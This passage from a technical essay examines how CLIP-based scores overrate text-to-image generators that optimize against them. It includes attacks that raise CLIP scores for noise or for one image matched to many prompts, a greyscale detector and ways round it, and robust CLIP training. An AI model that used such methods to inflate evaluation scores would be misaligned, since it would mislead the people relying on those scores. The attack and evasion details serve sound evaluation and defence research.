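Liu and colleagues tested FuseDream on 30,000 MS-COCO captions and reported R-precision with both AttnGAN's retrieval model and CLIP. They also included real photographs, older GANs and Big Sleep. Some of the systems had optimized for AttnGAN's score and others for CLIP's, so their table compares systems on both the score they optimized and one they didn't.

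| Pictures | R-precision with AttnGAN's model | R-precision with CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 68.58 | 82.84 | 6.09 |
| AttnGAN | 82.98 | 65.66 | 28.76 |
| DM-GAN | 91.87 | 65.45 | 27.34 |
| DF-GAN | not reported | 66.42 | 21.42 |
| Big Sleep | 28.75 | 91.89 | 66.46 |
| FuseDream, range of four versions | 63.67–66.06 | 96.43–98.46 | 21.16–25.24 |

No system in the table scores higher than the real photographs on a metric it did not optimize, including FID and the Inception Score. AttnGAN and DM-GAN score higher than the photographs on AttnGAN's model, which they had trained with, but 17 points lower on CLIP. Big Sleep and FuseDream score higher than the photographs on CLIP, but not on AttnGAN's model.

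The older GANs also show that a model can improve on an optimized score without its pictures fitting their captions any better, as measured by CLIP. The share of pictures that fail the older test falls from 17 percent for AttnGAN to 8 percent for DM-GAN, but the two models are level on CLIP. DF-GAN is level with them too, although Park and colleagues report that it trained without DAMSM.

Big Sleep's results are harder to interpret because its 63-point gap between the graders has two possible explanations, and both may be partly right. Most of its pictures may not show what their captions describe. Alternatively, AttnGAN's model may fail to recognize what the pictures show, because it was trained only on MS-COCO photographs and Big Sleep's FID of 66 means that its pictures look very different from those. Liu and colleagues found that Big Sleep produced no clearly recognizable picture even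 for the simple prompt "blue dog", but they report no human ratings that would show how much each explanation contributes.

FuseDream does much better on the older test. Its best version scores within 3 points of the photographs on AttnGAN's model, which had no part in making its pictures, and its generator, BigGAN, had never trained on MS-COCO. This is good evidence that many of the pictures roughly match their captions, but not that they match as well as photographs do, because AttnGAN's model picks the wrong caption for 31 percent of real photographs and probably misses many errors in generated pictures.

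FuseDream's CLIP result is still inflated. If every picture had the same p in the formula above, CLIP would score about one random caption in 530 higher than the true caption of a photograph, but only one in 6,400 higher than the true caption of a FuseDream picture.

A generated picture might score higher than a photograph without being adversarial, because a photograph contains many things that its caption leaves out, while a picture made from the caption can contain little else. If this were the whole explanation, FuseDream should also have scored higher than the photographs on AttnGAN's model, but it did not. This evidence is not conclusive, because that model was trained on MS-COCO photographs and may give them higher scores for that reason.

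Comparing FuseDream's own versions avoids this complication. FuseDream blends k starting points, and a larger k gives the search more numbers to adjust. With 256-pixel images, raising k from 5 to 10 cut the failure rate on CLIP from 3.6 to 1.5 percent. On AttnGAN's model, which the search did not use, the result went from 65.56 to 66.06, a change smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

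Liu and colleagues do not state which version of CLIP guided the search or which one graded the images. If it was the same one, the 98 percent score came from the model that FuseDream had optimized its images to satisfy. If the versions differed, the grading model was still only partly independent, because all of OpenAI's CLIP models were trained on the same data. The search used AugCLIP, which averages the CLIP score over altered copies of an image, so the inflation more likely comes from visible content that CLIP overrates than from fragile pixel patterns.

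### Agreement with people on ordinary images

CLIP scores can still be useful for judging generated pictures. In a test of four image-editing systems, none of which followed the gradient of a CLIP score, researchers had people rate edited pictures one at a time. They then compared 10,000 pairs of pictures made for the same prompt, leaving out pairs with equal ratings. The picture with the higher CLIPScore also had the higher human rating in 67 to 76 percent of pairs, depending on the prompt type and on whether CLIP scored the whole picture or only the edited part. Chance would give 50 percent. Agreement was highest for simple prompts with one object and one attribute, such as "a metal cat".

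CLIP R-precision matched people's judgments less often, in 53 to 72 percent of pairs. This is probably because it only records whether a picture passes. At least 95 percent of each system's pictures passed, so the two pictures in a pair often got the same result.

*A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) found that CLIP R-precision correlated well with human annotation for 3D generators guided by a diffusion model's noise predictions instead of by CLIP.

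Such tests measure how often CLIP is right about the pictures that certain generators produce. They are weak evidence about pictures that a search has chosen for their CLIP score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten ordinary pictures with a cosine above 0.35 match their captions, so the odds of a match are 9 to 1. Suppose also that a search finds mismatched pictures above 0.35 twenty times as easily as matching ones, perhaps because a slight change of colour is enough to raise the score. The odds become 9 to 20, and only 31 percent of the high-scoring pictures match.

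A validation study estimates the first figure, nine out of ten. The factor of twenty depends on the search, and no test on ordinary pictures can reveal it. CLIPScore can therefore match human judgments of most pictures and still rank two methods in the wrong order if one optimized CLIP, as happened in GLIDE's human test.

### Grading with a different model

The simplest remedy is to optimize with one CLIP model and grade with another, as Lee and Chang did with their 3D objects. Dream Fields, the earlier program in their comparison, gives the clearest evidence of how well this works. It represents an object as a small neural network that computes the colour and density at each point in space, and adjusts the network using CLIP's gradient on views from random directions.

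*Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021) generated objects for 153 MS-COCO captions with each of three guiding models and graded each set with all three. Two of the models were OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. The third, LiT, works the same way but was trained on a different collection of 3.6 billion images. Bold marks the cases where the guiding model was also the grader.

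| Guiding model | Graded by CLIP B/32 | Graded by CLIP B/16 | Graded by LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
| CLIP B/32 | **86.6%** | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8% | **93.5%** | 35.6% |
| LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | **88.9%** |

Each set of objects has higher retrieval scores than the photographs on the model that guided it, and lower scores on the other two. The researchers rendered the test pictures from a higher camera angle than the search had used, but the scores in bold are still high. Testing from a new angle therefore does not remove the need to test with a different model.

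The score also depends on which held-out model is used. When one CLIP model scores objects made with the other, it matches 60 to 74 percent of them to their captions. LiT matches only 36 to 43 percent of the same objects, although it does nearly as well as CLIP on photographs. This suggests that OpenAI's two CLIP models share errors that LiT does not make. The CLIP models still match 60 to 67 percent of the objects made with LiT, but these objects may be better, since the researchers found that LiT produced the most detailed shapes and textures. Objects made with CLIP B/32 had the highest score from a held-out model, 74.2 percent, yet they looked too smooth and simple.

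*DreamFusion* (2022) used this evaluation on a 3D generator guided by Google's Imagen diffusion model. The paper notes that competing methods trained with CLIP have an "unfair advantage" when CLIP is also the grader, and it puts scores in parentheses where the guiding model and the grader are the same. It also rebuilt Dream Fields with its own, better way of representing objects. The rebuilt version scored 99.9 percent with its guiding model as the grader and 78.6 percent with ViT-B/32, which had not guided it. The second score is slightly above the photographs' 77.1 and DreamFusion's 75.1.

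By the usual standard, this is a success on a held-out evaluator. The researchers then removed the colours and rendered only the shaded surfaces. ViT-B/32 matched 1.3 percent of the rebuilt Dream Fields objects to their captions, close to chance, and 42.5 percent of DreamFusion's. The colours on the Dream Fields objects had matched the captions, but the shapes beneath them had not. Removing the colours exposed this mismatch, which switching to a different evaluator had not.

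A second CLIP model also has trouble detecting repeated parts, because it scores one view at a time. An early version of DreamFusion scored highest on plain coloured renderings but generated a bulldog with several heads. *Let 2D Diffusion Model Know 3D-Consistency for Robust Text-to-3D Generation* (2023) shows an inconsistent 3D scene with a higher CLIP-based score than a consistent one.

Easy prompts weaken the check further. *TextMesh* (2023) compared generators on 35 prompts, mostly for single objects, using three CLIP models as graders. CLIP-Mesh, which optimizes objects with CLIP's gradient, scored 100, 100 and 99.0 percent, ahead of DreamFusion's 94.3, 97.1 and 97.1. In DreamFusion's own comparison on the 153 MS-COCO captions, CLIP-Mesh had scored lower than DreamFusion, with 67.8 against 75.1 percent on ViT-B/32. When nearly every object passes, the systems differ by only one or two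 prompts, and those differences favour the system that optimized CLIP.

Grading with a second CLIP model nevertheless became common in this field. *Alpha-CLIP* (2023) used the same 153 prompts, guided its objects with a ViT-B/16 model and graded them with ViT-B/32. This is better than grading with the guiding model, but Dream Fields' table suggests that a model trained on different data would be a stricter test.

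### Fine-tuned CLIP and human judges

Another approach, used by Park and colleagues, is to fine-tune the grading CLIP on images like those in the benchmark. *DSE-GAN* (2022) adopted their approach after finding that many generators had a much higher R-precision than real images. It used one CLIP fine-tuned on birds and another on MS-COCO, and states that these agree better with human judgments.

Park and colleagues' own data support this only in part. They showed people an image generated by DM-GAN and two captions that differed in their adjectives, such as a bird with a "red beak" or a "blue beak", and asked which caption fitted better. They then checked how often each retrieval model chose the same caption as people did.

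| Test | DAMSM agrees with people | Fine-tuned CLIP agrees with people | One person agrees with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, colour | 54.9% | 56.4% | 81.7% |
| Birds, shape | 52.7% | 52.2% | 70.0% |
| Flowers, colour | 52.3% | 65.3% | 80.5% |
| Flowers, shape | 48.0% | 52.0% | 68.8% |

CLIP has a clear lead only on flower colours. In the other tests, both models score close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The task is unusually hard for CLIP because it requires matching colours and shapes to the right parts of an object, which ordinary R-precision seldom does. DM-GAN had also trained with DAMSM, which may have made DAMSM look worse than it would on other pictures. The new metric's main benefit was its independence from the generators. Fine-tuning can't restore that independence for a generator guided by CLIP, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original CLIP's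 weights and may keep many of its errors.

Human judges avoid the problem, since no generator in these comparisons was optimized with gradients through their opinions. *Attribute-Centric Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) used the fine-tuned CLIP metric but also asked 12 people to rank the pictures, on the grounds that model scores don't fully match human perception. Human judging is slow and expensive, so a developer can collect votes for a final comparison but hardly for every setting tried. People also disagree with each other. In the table above, one person's choice matched the average of the others in only 69 to 82 percent of cases.

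### When the generator only shares CLIP's text encoder

Many diffusion models never optimize a CLIP score but use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt. CLIP scoring can still favour these models, though more mildly. *SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) compared images from two similar diffusion models on three sets of prompts. One model used the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, and the other used that of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an open-source counterpart. The model with the ViT-L/14 encoder scored higher on all three sets when ViT-L/14 did the scoring, but the other model scored higher when ViT-H/14 did.

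Rambhatla and Misra suspect that the pictures retain some trace of the encoder used for the prompt, and that the matching CLIP responds to it. With only two generators, the pattern could have another cause, but a further result fits their explanation. On another metric built from CLIP's embeddings, the generator with the OpenCLIP encoder did better when the metric used OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32, while the generator with the ViT-L/14 encoder again did better under ViT-L/14. The advantage may therefore be specific to one encoder rather than shared by all of OpenAI's models.

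The bias seems small relative to real differences in quality. Rambhatla and Misra also compared generators that encoded prompts with CLIP against generators that used T5, a language model trained only on text. In ten comparisons covering attributes, colours, counts, shapes and positions, people preferred the T5 generator nine times, and it had the higher CLIPScore seven times. CLIPScore matched people's preference in eight comparisons. In the other two, the generator with the CLIP encoder scored higher, as a shared-encoder bias would predict, but two cases are too few to establish such a bias.

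Their own metric, SelfEval, needs no outside model. It takes a real photograph and several captions, uses the diffusion model to estimate how probable the photograph is under each caption, and counts how often the true caption gives the highest probability. It also matched human judgments in eight of the same ten comparisons. Because it uses only real photographs, it can't detect a flaw in a particular generated picture.

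Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) report a more striking example of a score above that of photographs in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, a study of training captions. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on 10 million pictures, once with the original web captions and once with better captions written by a program. They measured R-precision with CLIP on MS-COCO and asked people to select the pictures that followed their prompts.

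| Pictures | R-precision with CLIP | Pictures that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.8 | 29.3% |
| Further trained, original captions | 91.3 | 33.4% |
| Further trained, new captions | 93.8 | 48.1% |
| Real photographs | 83.5 | not tested |

Stable Diffusion's R-precision is 9 points higher than the photographs', yet people accepted fewer than a third of its pictures. With the new captions, the share of accepted pictures rose by almost 19 points and R-precision by one. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the raters judged versions that had trained four times as long as those scored for R-precision. But R-precision had little room to rise in any case, even though people saw much to improve.

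The high retrieval scores may be partly due to Stable Diffusion encoding its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the generator and the metric both rely on CLIP. The test's leniency probably contributes too, because a picture with the right objects in the wrong places will usually pass. On a separate measure of position, Stable Diffusion scored 57.6, compared with 100 for the photographs.

Stable Diffusion reached 93 percent without following CLIP's gradient, so a score above that of photographs doesn't prove that a generator exploited the scoring model. The stronger evidence that FuseDream did so is that its lead disappeared when a different model scored the images.

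### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Researchers moved gradually from AttnGAN's retrieval model to CLIP. *Unifying Multimodal Transformer for Bi-directional Image and Text Generation* (2021) reported R-precision with both an older image-and-text network and CLIP. It also reported plain CLIP similarity, because R-precision doesn't measure how well a single picture fits its text. *Fine-grained Cross-modal Fusion* still used AttnGAN's version of R-precision in 2023.

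CLIP scores are still in use in 2026, generally alongside other measures. *Golden RPG* (2026), a paper on prompts with several objects, lists the CLIP cosine similarity between a picture and its prompt among the metrics the field expects. It adds scores for separate regions of the picture, a vote by human users, and a test of whether the picture is closer to the correct prompt than to one with two attributes swapped.

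All of the automatic alignment scores come from CLIP embeddings, so an error in CLIP can affect several of them together. The swap test depends on matching attributes to objects, which CLIP does badly. When Rambhatla and Misra tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on this task with real pictures, it was right 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only the user vote in *Golden RPG* measures alignment without CLIP.

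CLIP has also spread to applied work. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) used ViT-L/14 to check whether generated pictures of accidents fit their incident reports. Its researchers took into account that even unrelated pictures and texts have a positive cosine. They scored all the mismatched pairs too, and expressed the difference as

d = (average cosine of matched pairs − average cosine of mismatched pairs) / pooled standard deviation

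where the pooled standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. This gives the cosine a meaningful zero, which a bare CLIP score lacks. It would not correct for optimization, because a generator guided by CLIP would raise the first average much more than the second. The researchers also had to shorten the reports, since CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, or some 50 to 60 words, and can't check anything beyond that.

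Lightning AI still makes CLIPScore easy to report by offering it as a ready-made metric with a choice of CLIP models. An older page of its documentation calls the score "highly correlated with human judgement". That description fits the tests by Hessel and colleagues, which used captions of ordinary pictures. But Rambhatla and Misra urge caution when evaluating generated pictures with any metric that uses CLIP's features if the generator contains a CLIP encoder.

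Some researchers now score pictures with models that answer questions about them. VQAScore is the probability such a model assigns to a picture being an accurate depiction of the prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* compared VQAScore with human ratings of leading image and video generators and found that it matched them significantly better than CLIP scores did. The paper also used VQAScore to improve the generators' output. VQAScore is no longer a held-out evaluator for those improved pictures, so another model or a group of people has to grade them.

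## Direct attacks on the score and CLIP models trained to resist them

The image generators of 2021 exposed CLIP's errors incidentally. Later researchers looked for these errors deliberately, by altering images only to change CLIP's score. Others retrained CLIP to resist such alterations and used the new model in the earlier generators to test whether CLIP's gradient had caused the textures and nonsense drawings.

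### A higher score for noise than for a good picture

Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, tested attacks on CLIP similarity as a metric for image editing. They used TEdBench, a test in which a system edits a photograph to follow a text request, and scored three kinds of image against the text: photographs edited by Imagic, a strong editing system; the unedited photographs; and random noise. They then changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 to lower the scores of the edited photographs and raise those of the other two. They repeated the attack on CLIP-JEM, their own version of CLIP trained to resist such changes.

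| Image | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by Imagic | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Unedited photograph | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

Ordinary CLIP ranked the untouched images correctly. After the attack, unedited photographs scored well above Imagic's pictures, and noise scored 0.10 above them. The attacked noise scored level with Imagic's untouched pictures. CLIP-JEM kept the right order, but the edited pictures' lead over the unedited ones shrank from 0.0205 to 0.0085.

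CLIP also made errors without being attacked. Ganz and Elad blended Imagic's pictures with random noise, and ordinary CLIP gave higher scores to noisier versions, up to a noise share of 0.45. CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased.

### One image for ten paintings

*FoCLIP* describes an attack that makes a single image score high for many texts at once. It starts from a picture of sunflowers and follows CLIP's gradient towards ten prompts with the titles and painters of famous artworks. If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and prompt i, the search minimizes

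Loss = −mean(sᵢ) + α · variance(sᵢ) + β · R

The variance term keeps the search from favouring some prompts over others. R penalises pixel values outside a chosen range, and α and β set the strength of the two terms.

The attack raised the similarity by 42.7 percent on average, and by 27.3 percent in a test with ImageNet categories. The paper doesn't state the baseline for these percentages, so the cosines are easier to interpret. With pixel values limited to between 0 and 1, the image's cosine similarity averaged about 0.66 over the ten prompts and reached 0.709 for the *Mona Lisa*, far above CLIP's usual range.

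The researchers found this image nearly as clear as their clearest one, which had tighter pixel limits and averaged only 0.32. Plain gradient search had left noise-like artifacts. But they judged clarity by eye and report no ratings from other people.

Converting the manipulated images to greyscale lowered their scores by 63.2 percent on average, compared with 8.5 percent for ordinary images. The researchers suggest that CLIP relies heavily on colour, but the small drop for ordinary images makes it more likely that the search had stored much of its pattern in colour differences, which greyscale removes.

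The detector measures this fall. For N prompts c₁ to c_N, it computes

D = (1/N) Σᵢ |s(x, cᵢ) − s(grey(x), cᵢ)|

and flags a high-scoring image x if both D and the ratio of D to the original score exceed set thresholds. An image at 0.66 that loses 63.2 percent drops to 0.24, so D is 0.42. An ordinary image at 0.25 that loses 8.5 percent drops to 0.23, and D is only 0.02.

The reported precision of 91 percent is probably too high for new images, because the researchers appear to have tuned the thresholds on the same images they used to measure it. They also tested one ordinary image for every manipulated one. At that ratio, 91 percent precision means about ten correct alarms for each false one. If only one image in 100 were manipulated, about 9 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

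An attacker who knew about the detector could also include a grey copy in the search, or use only grey images, for which D is always zero. *FoCLIP* argues that evading the detector would make high scores harder to reach, but reports no such attack. It acknowledges that the detector may not work against other methods. FuseDream, for example, averaged the score over random colour changes, so its pictures probably depend less on exact colours.

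### Training CLIP on altered images

A more ambitious remedy is to change CLIP itself. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, used adversarial training, which shows a model altered images while it is still learning:

1. Take a batch of images with their captions.
2. For each image, search for a small change that lowers its similarity with its own caption as much as possible. The search takes five gradient steps and scales the change back whenever it exceeds a fixed size.
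3. Adjust the image encoder so that the altered images match their own captions again.
4. Repeat with a new batch, and search for new changes against the updated encoder.

In symbols, the training solves

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), g(t)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.5

where θ stands for the image encoder's parameters, x is an image with caption t, δ is the change and L is a loss that grows as the match gets worse. The text encoder g stays fixed. A change of length 1.5 spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values alters each by about 1/255.

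A rough calculation shows why this affects the gradient. For a small change, the lowest similarity that the search can reach is about

s(x) − 1.5 · ‖∇ₓ s(x)‖

To raise this value, training has to make the gradient shorter without lowering the similarity. The encoder can do that by responding less to faint patterns. It must still respond to the shape of a bird to match the picture with a caption about a bird, so more of the remaining gradient should follow visible features.

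Researchers had already seen this in image classifiers, where following the gradient towards a category changes the picture in ways that a person recognizes. They called the property perceptually aligned gradients. Ganz and Elad found it in CLIP after adversarial training. The original model's gradients looked meaningless, with blocks that came from the patches into which the encoder divides a picture. Averaging the gradients over randomly noised copies of the picture improved them somewhat, much as augmentations do in a search, but adversarial training improved them more.

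CLIP-JEM, from the 2024 paper, adds a second kind of training image, one made to score high for a caption. The original CLIP was never trained on such images. To make each one, the program starts from noise and follows the model's own gradient for 50 steps. Training then lowers the model's score for that image and raises its score for the real one. In a short trial, Ganz and Elad found that this training term alone gave no meaningful pictures, adversarial training alone gave recognizable but unrealistic ones, and the combination worked best.

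### The old programs with a new scorer

In 2023, Ganz and Elad replaced CLIP with CLIPAG, their adversarially trained version, in the published code of CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP, and changed no other settings. If the pictures improve when only the scorer changes, the original CLIP's gradient must have contributed to the artifacts.

CLIPDraw generated drawings for 100 prompts, with and without augmentation. Two other CLIP models scored the drawings by R-precision, the share of drawings matched to the correct prompt out of the 100. A model trained on people's ratings of photographs was also used to pick the better-looking drawing in each pair.

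| Scorer in CLIPDraw | Augmentation | Prompt found by ConvNeXt | Prompt found by ViT-H/14 | Preferred for looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2% | 1% | 22% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% | 78% |
| CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% | 34% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% | 66% |

Without augmentation, held-out models identified the drawings made with ordinary CLIP no better than chance, confirming what Frans and colleagues had seen by eye. When only the scorer was changed, up to a third of the drawings became identifiable, so the original scorer's gradient was part of the cause of the failure.

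But augmentation alone, with CLIP unchanged, helped more than CLIPAG alone. The nonsense drawings therefore also depended on the search following the gradient of a single view. With augmentation, ViT-H/14 identified only two more of the 100 drawings when CLIPAG replaced CLIP, although ConvNeXt identified 21 more.

The results for VQGAN+CLIP are weaker. With CLIPAG, the average cosine similarity for 100 MS-COCO captions, measured by ViT-H/14, rose from 0.334 to 0.343. Ganz and Elad show example pictures that look better, but they did not count patches of unwanted texture or repeated objects, and a gain of 0.009 in similarity can't establish that CLIPAG removed them.

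Replacing CLIP with CLIPAG may have changed the training data as well as the training method. CLIPAG started from an open CLIP model trained on LAION data, while the original programs normally load OpenAI's CLIP. The two models used for grading were also trained on LAION data, which could favour CLIPAG.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* makes a cleaner comparison in this respect, because its ordinary and robust models share the same starting weights. The researchers adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its embedding resembled that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, this produced only adversarial noise, while the robust version gave a picture with the right content.

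CLIPAG could also make pictures without curves or a GAN. Ganz and Elad started from a blurry arrangement of colours, kept the augmentations and adjusted the pixels for 1,000 steps. This produced recognizable scenes, whereas a similar pixel search in the CLIPDraw paper had produced textures without shapes. On the 100 MS-COCO captions, the pictures averaged 36.8 on ViT-H/14, above both versions of VQGAN+CLIP. But their FID on a larger set was 42.3, compared with 27.5 for DALL-E, so they looked much less like photographs.

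CLIPAG still depended on augmentations for this. In the 2024 paper, Ganz and Elad trained a larger CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM with the same architecture and compared their pictures:

| Scorer | Augmentation | FID | CLIP similarity × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |

CLIP-JEM's pictures had by far the best FID, but those from CLIPAG with augmentation had a higher CLIP similarity. Choosing by similarity alone would therefore have favoured the less realistic pictures. CLIP may still have ranked them correctly on caption match, which FID doesn't measure.

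Ganz and Elad also used CLIP-JEM in CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP without augmentation. In their examples, ordinary CLIP led to meaningless pictures, while CLIP-JEM led to recognizable ones. The CLIP-JEM pictures looked comparable to those made using ordinary CLIP with augmentation, and took less computation to make.

### Searching at every resolution

Another way to get recognizable pictures leaves CLIP as it is and changes the search. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, wrote the change to an image as a sum of 224 layers, from a single pixel to 224 × 224 pixels:

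x = x₀ + Σᵣ enlarge(Pᵣ), for r = 1 to 224

Here x₀ is the starting image, and Pᵣ is a layer of r × r pixels that the program enlarges to full size. The search adjusts all the layers together to raise the CLIP similarity. At each step it also randomly shifts the image and adds noise.

The largest layer could produce any image by itself, so the method makes coarse changes easier to reach but doesn't rule out adversarial patterns. Each pixel of the 8 × 8 layer covers a 28 × 28 block of 784 pixels in the full image. Suppose that enlarging a layer repeats each value across its block. If all 784 pixels should get brighter by the same small amount, their gradients add up, and this layer moves the block 784 times as far as a direct step on the pixels would. If half should get brighter and half darker by that amount, the gradients cancel and the layer doesn't change. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used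 a smoother kind of enlargement, but the same principle applies.

With a prompt for a photograph of the University of Cambridge, they saw the same progression that Fort and Whitaker later reported, from noise to an easily recognizable picture. Random noise and shifts made the shapes of buildings visible before the other resolutions were added. When they started with a portrait of Isaac Newton and a prompt for Albert Einstein, the search mainly changed the face.

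These are selected examples, but all of them used ordinary CLIP as the scorer. They support the conclusion from CLIPDraw that a fragile gradient causes the worst artifacts only when the search follows it too closely.

Fort and Whitaker's Direct Ascent Synthesis (2025) developed this method further. Their pictures also matched photographs in how power is divided between coarse and fine patterns. In photographs, a pattern's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so a pattern with twice as many stripes has about a quarter of the power. Fort and Whitaker report that quality still varied between runs and prompts, and that some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason. They have no complete theory of why using many resolutions suppresses adversarial patterns.

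The method closely resembles VQGAN+CLIP. Both follow the gradient of CLIP similarity averaged over copies of the image with random alterations, including shifts and noise. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts a grid of codes instead of pixel layers, and its decoder supplies plausible surfaces. Its crops of different sizes serve partly the same purpose as the method's different resolutions. When the program shrinks a large crop to CLIP's input size, the fine detail disappears and only the broad composition can raise the score.

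The penalty on VQGAN's latent works much like the distance limit in adversarial attacks. An attack usually maximizes the score within a fixed distance of a starting image. Penalizing the squared size of the latent has a similar effect, except that the distance depends on the penalty's strength and differs from picture to picture. The artists' programs and later research on attacks used nearly the same search, and details such as this penalty largely determined whether it produced noise or a picture.

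### Recognizable pictures from an unreliable judge

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also built an image classifier that looks at several shifted, noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. Attacks on it produced recognizable pictures. They proposed that if attacks on a model usually make sense to people, the model will be hard to fool.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested that classifier with stronger attacks. They averaged the gradient over up to 100 random versions of each image and bypassed a step in the classifier that obscured the gradient. With changes of up to 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 11 percent, from 62 percent under the original attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it fell from 48 to 14 percent. The gradients still led to recognizable pictures, so such gradients don't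 guarantee that a model is hard to fool. An attacker could use the same averaging against AugCLIP, FuseDream's averaged score.

In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) examined when a higher score means that another model can recognize the target. They altered photographs to raise each one's similarity to the name of a different category, using six models: ordinary CLIP, four adversarially trained versions, and SigLIP, a related model with another training objective. They then tested the results with a separate classifier trained on labelled photographs without captions.

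Its evidence for a target category a was

S = change in m(a) − average change in m(b) over 16 random categories b

where m is the classifier's score for a category relative to the others. The subtraction removes changes that would have favoured any category. For reference, Yang and Zhou blended photographs half and half with a real photograph of the target, and set the reference level at 5.37.

With changes of up to 4/255, the evidence was close to zero for every model. With changes of up to 64/255, it averaged 5.24 for the best robust model and about 0.8 for ordinary CLIP. No model reached the reference level, but a repeat of the blending test put that level at 4.65, which three of the results would have exceeded. Yang and Zhou therefore leave open whether the best attacks had made the target recognizable.

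Within each robust model, images that gained more similarity also tended to gain more evidence of the target from the independent classifier, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0, so a rise in its score after an attack gave practically no information about whether that evidence had increased. A stronger attack raised the similarity as high as 0.63, compared with 0.49 for the standard attack, but produced no more evidence.

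A robust CLIP score is thus more informative, but with a correlation of 0.5, the two measures still disagree on many images. The results also don't support comparing scores between models. In the first comparison of three models, ordinary CLIP had the highest similarity but the lowest evidence. Yang and Zhou used no human judges, so their results concern recognition by another network rather than by people.

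### The limits of robust training

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images. Ganz and Elad kept the adversarial changes to CLIPAG's training images small because they feared that larger ones would damage what CLIP had already learned. But robust training raised a ViT-B/32 CLIP's agreement with people about which of two images looked more like a third from 85.1 to 91.1 percent, according to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. Under adversarial changes of up to 4/255, agreement fell to zero for the ordinary model and 71.8 percent for the robust one. The test compares images only with other images, so it doesn't show that the robust model is better at matching images with captions.

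The protection also covers only small changes to an image, while a generator that produces a whole image is not limited to small changes. A change of 2/255 in every pixel value has a total length of 3.04, and CLIP-JEM's training used a limit of 3.0. If that limit is a length, as it was for CLIPAG, the attack in the table of Imagic scores barely exceeded the changes used in training.

The protection a model gains from training also depends on the attacks used. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) examined images altered to score lower against a simple text such as "A photo of a dog". Only 64.8 percent of them also scored lower against richer descriptions, and 28.6 percent did so when the score compared parts of the image with such descriptions. Training on the simple attack may therefore give less protection to other ways of scoring how well an image matches a text.

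The prompt can also be attacked. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) changed one or two characters in a search query to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated text. CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM both keep the original text encoder, so their training doesn't address attacks like this.

Written words remain a problem too. CLIPAG's picture of a fiesta contained an attempt at the word "fiesta", and other pictures contained attempts at "town" and "tower", which were in their prompts. This is understandable because a word changes the pixels far more than the training attacks do, and its meaning often fits the caption. Fort and Whitaker's multi-resolution search also produced written words. Removing CLIP's response to writing takes a separate method, such as Liu and colleagues' suppression of attention heads.

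A smoother gradient also doesn't teach CLIP how the objects in a scene relate to each other. On T2I-CompBench, pictures made with the large CLIP-JEM beat Stable Diffusion 2 at matching colours to objects, 0.57 to 0.51, but fell below its score for spatial relations, 0.08 to 0.13. Ganz and Elad attribute the low spatial score to the original CLIP's weakness with positions. Counting errors probably persist for a similar reason. Adversarial training changes each pixel slightly and trains the model to match the altered image to the same caption, which adds nothing to help it distinguish one raccoon from five.
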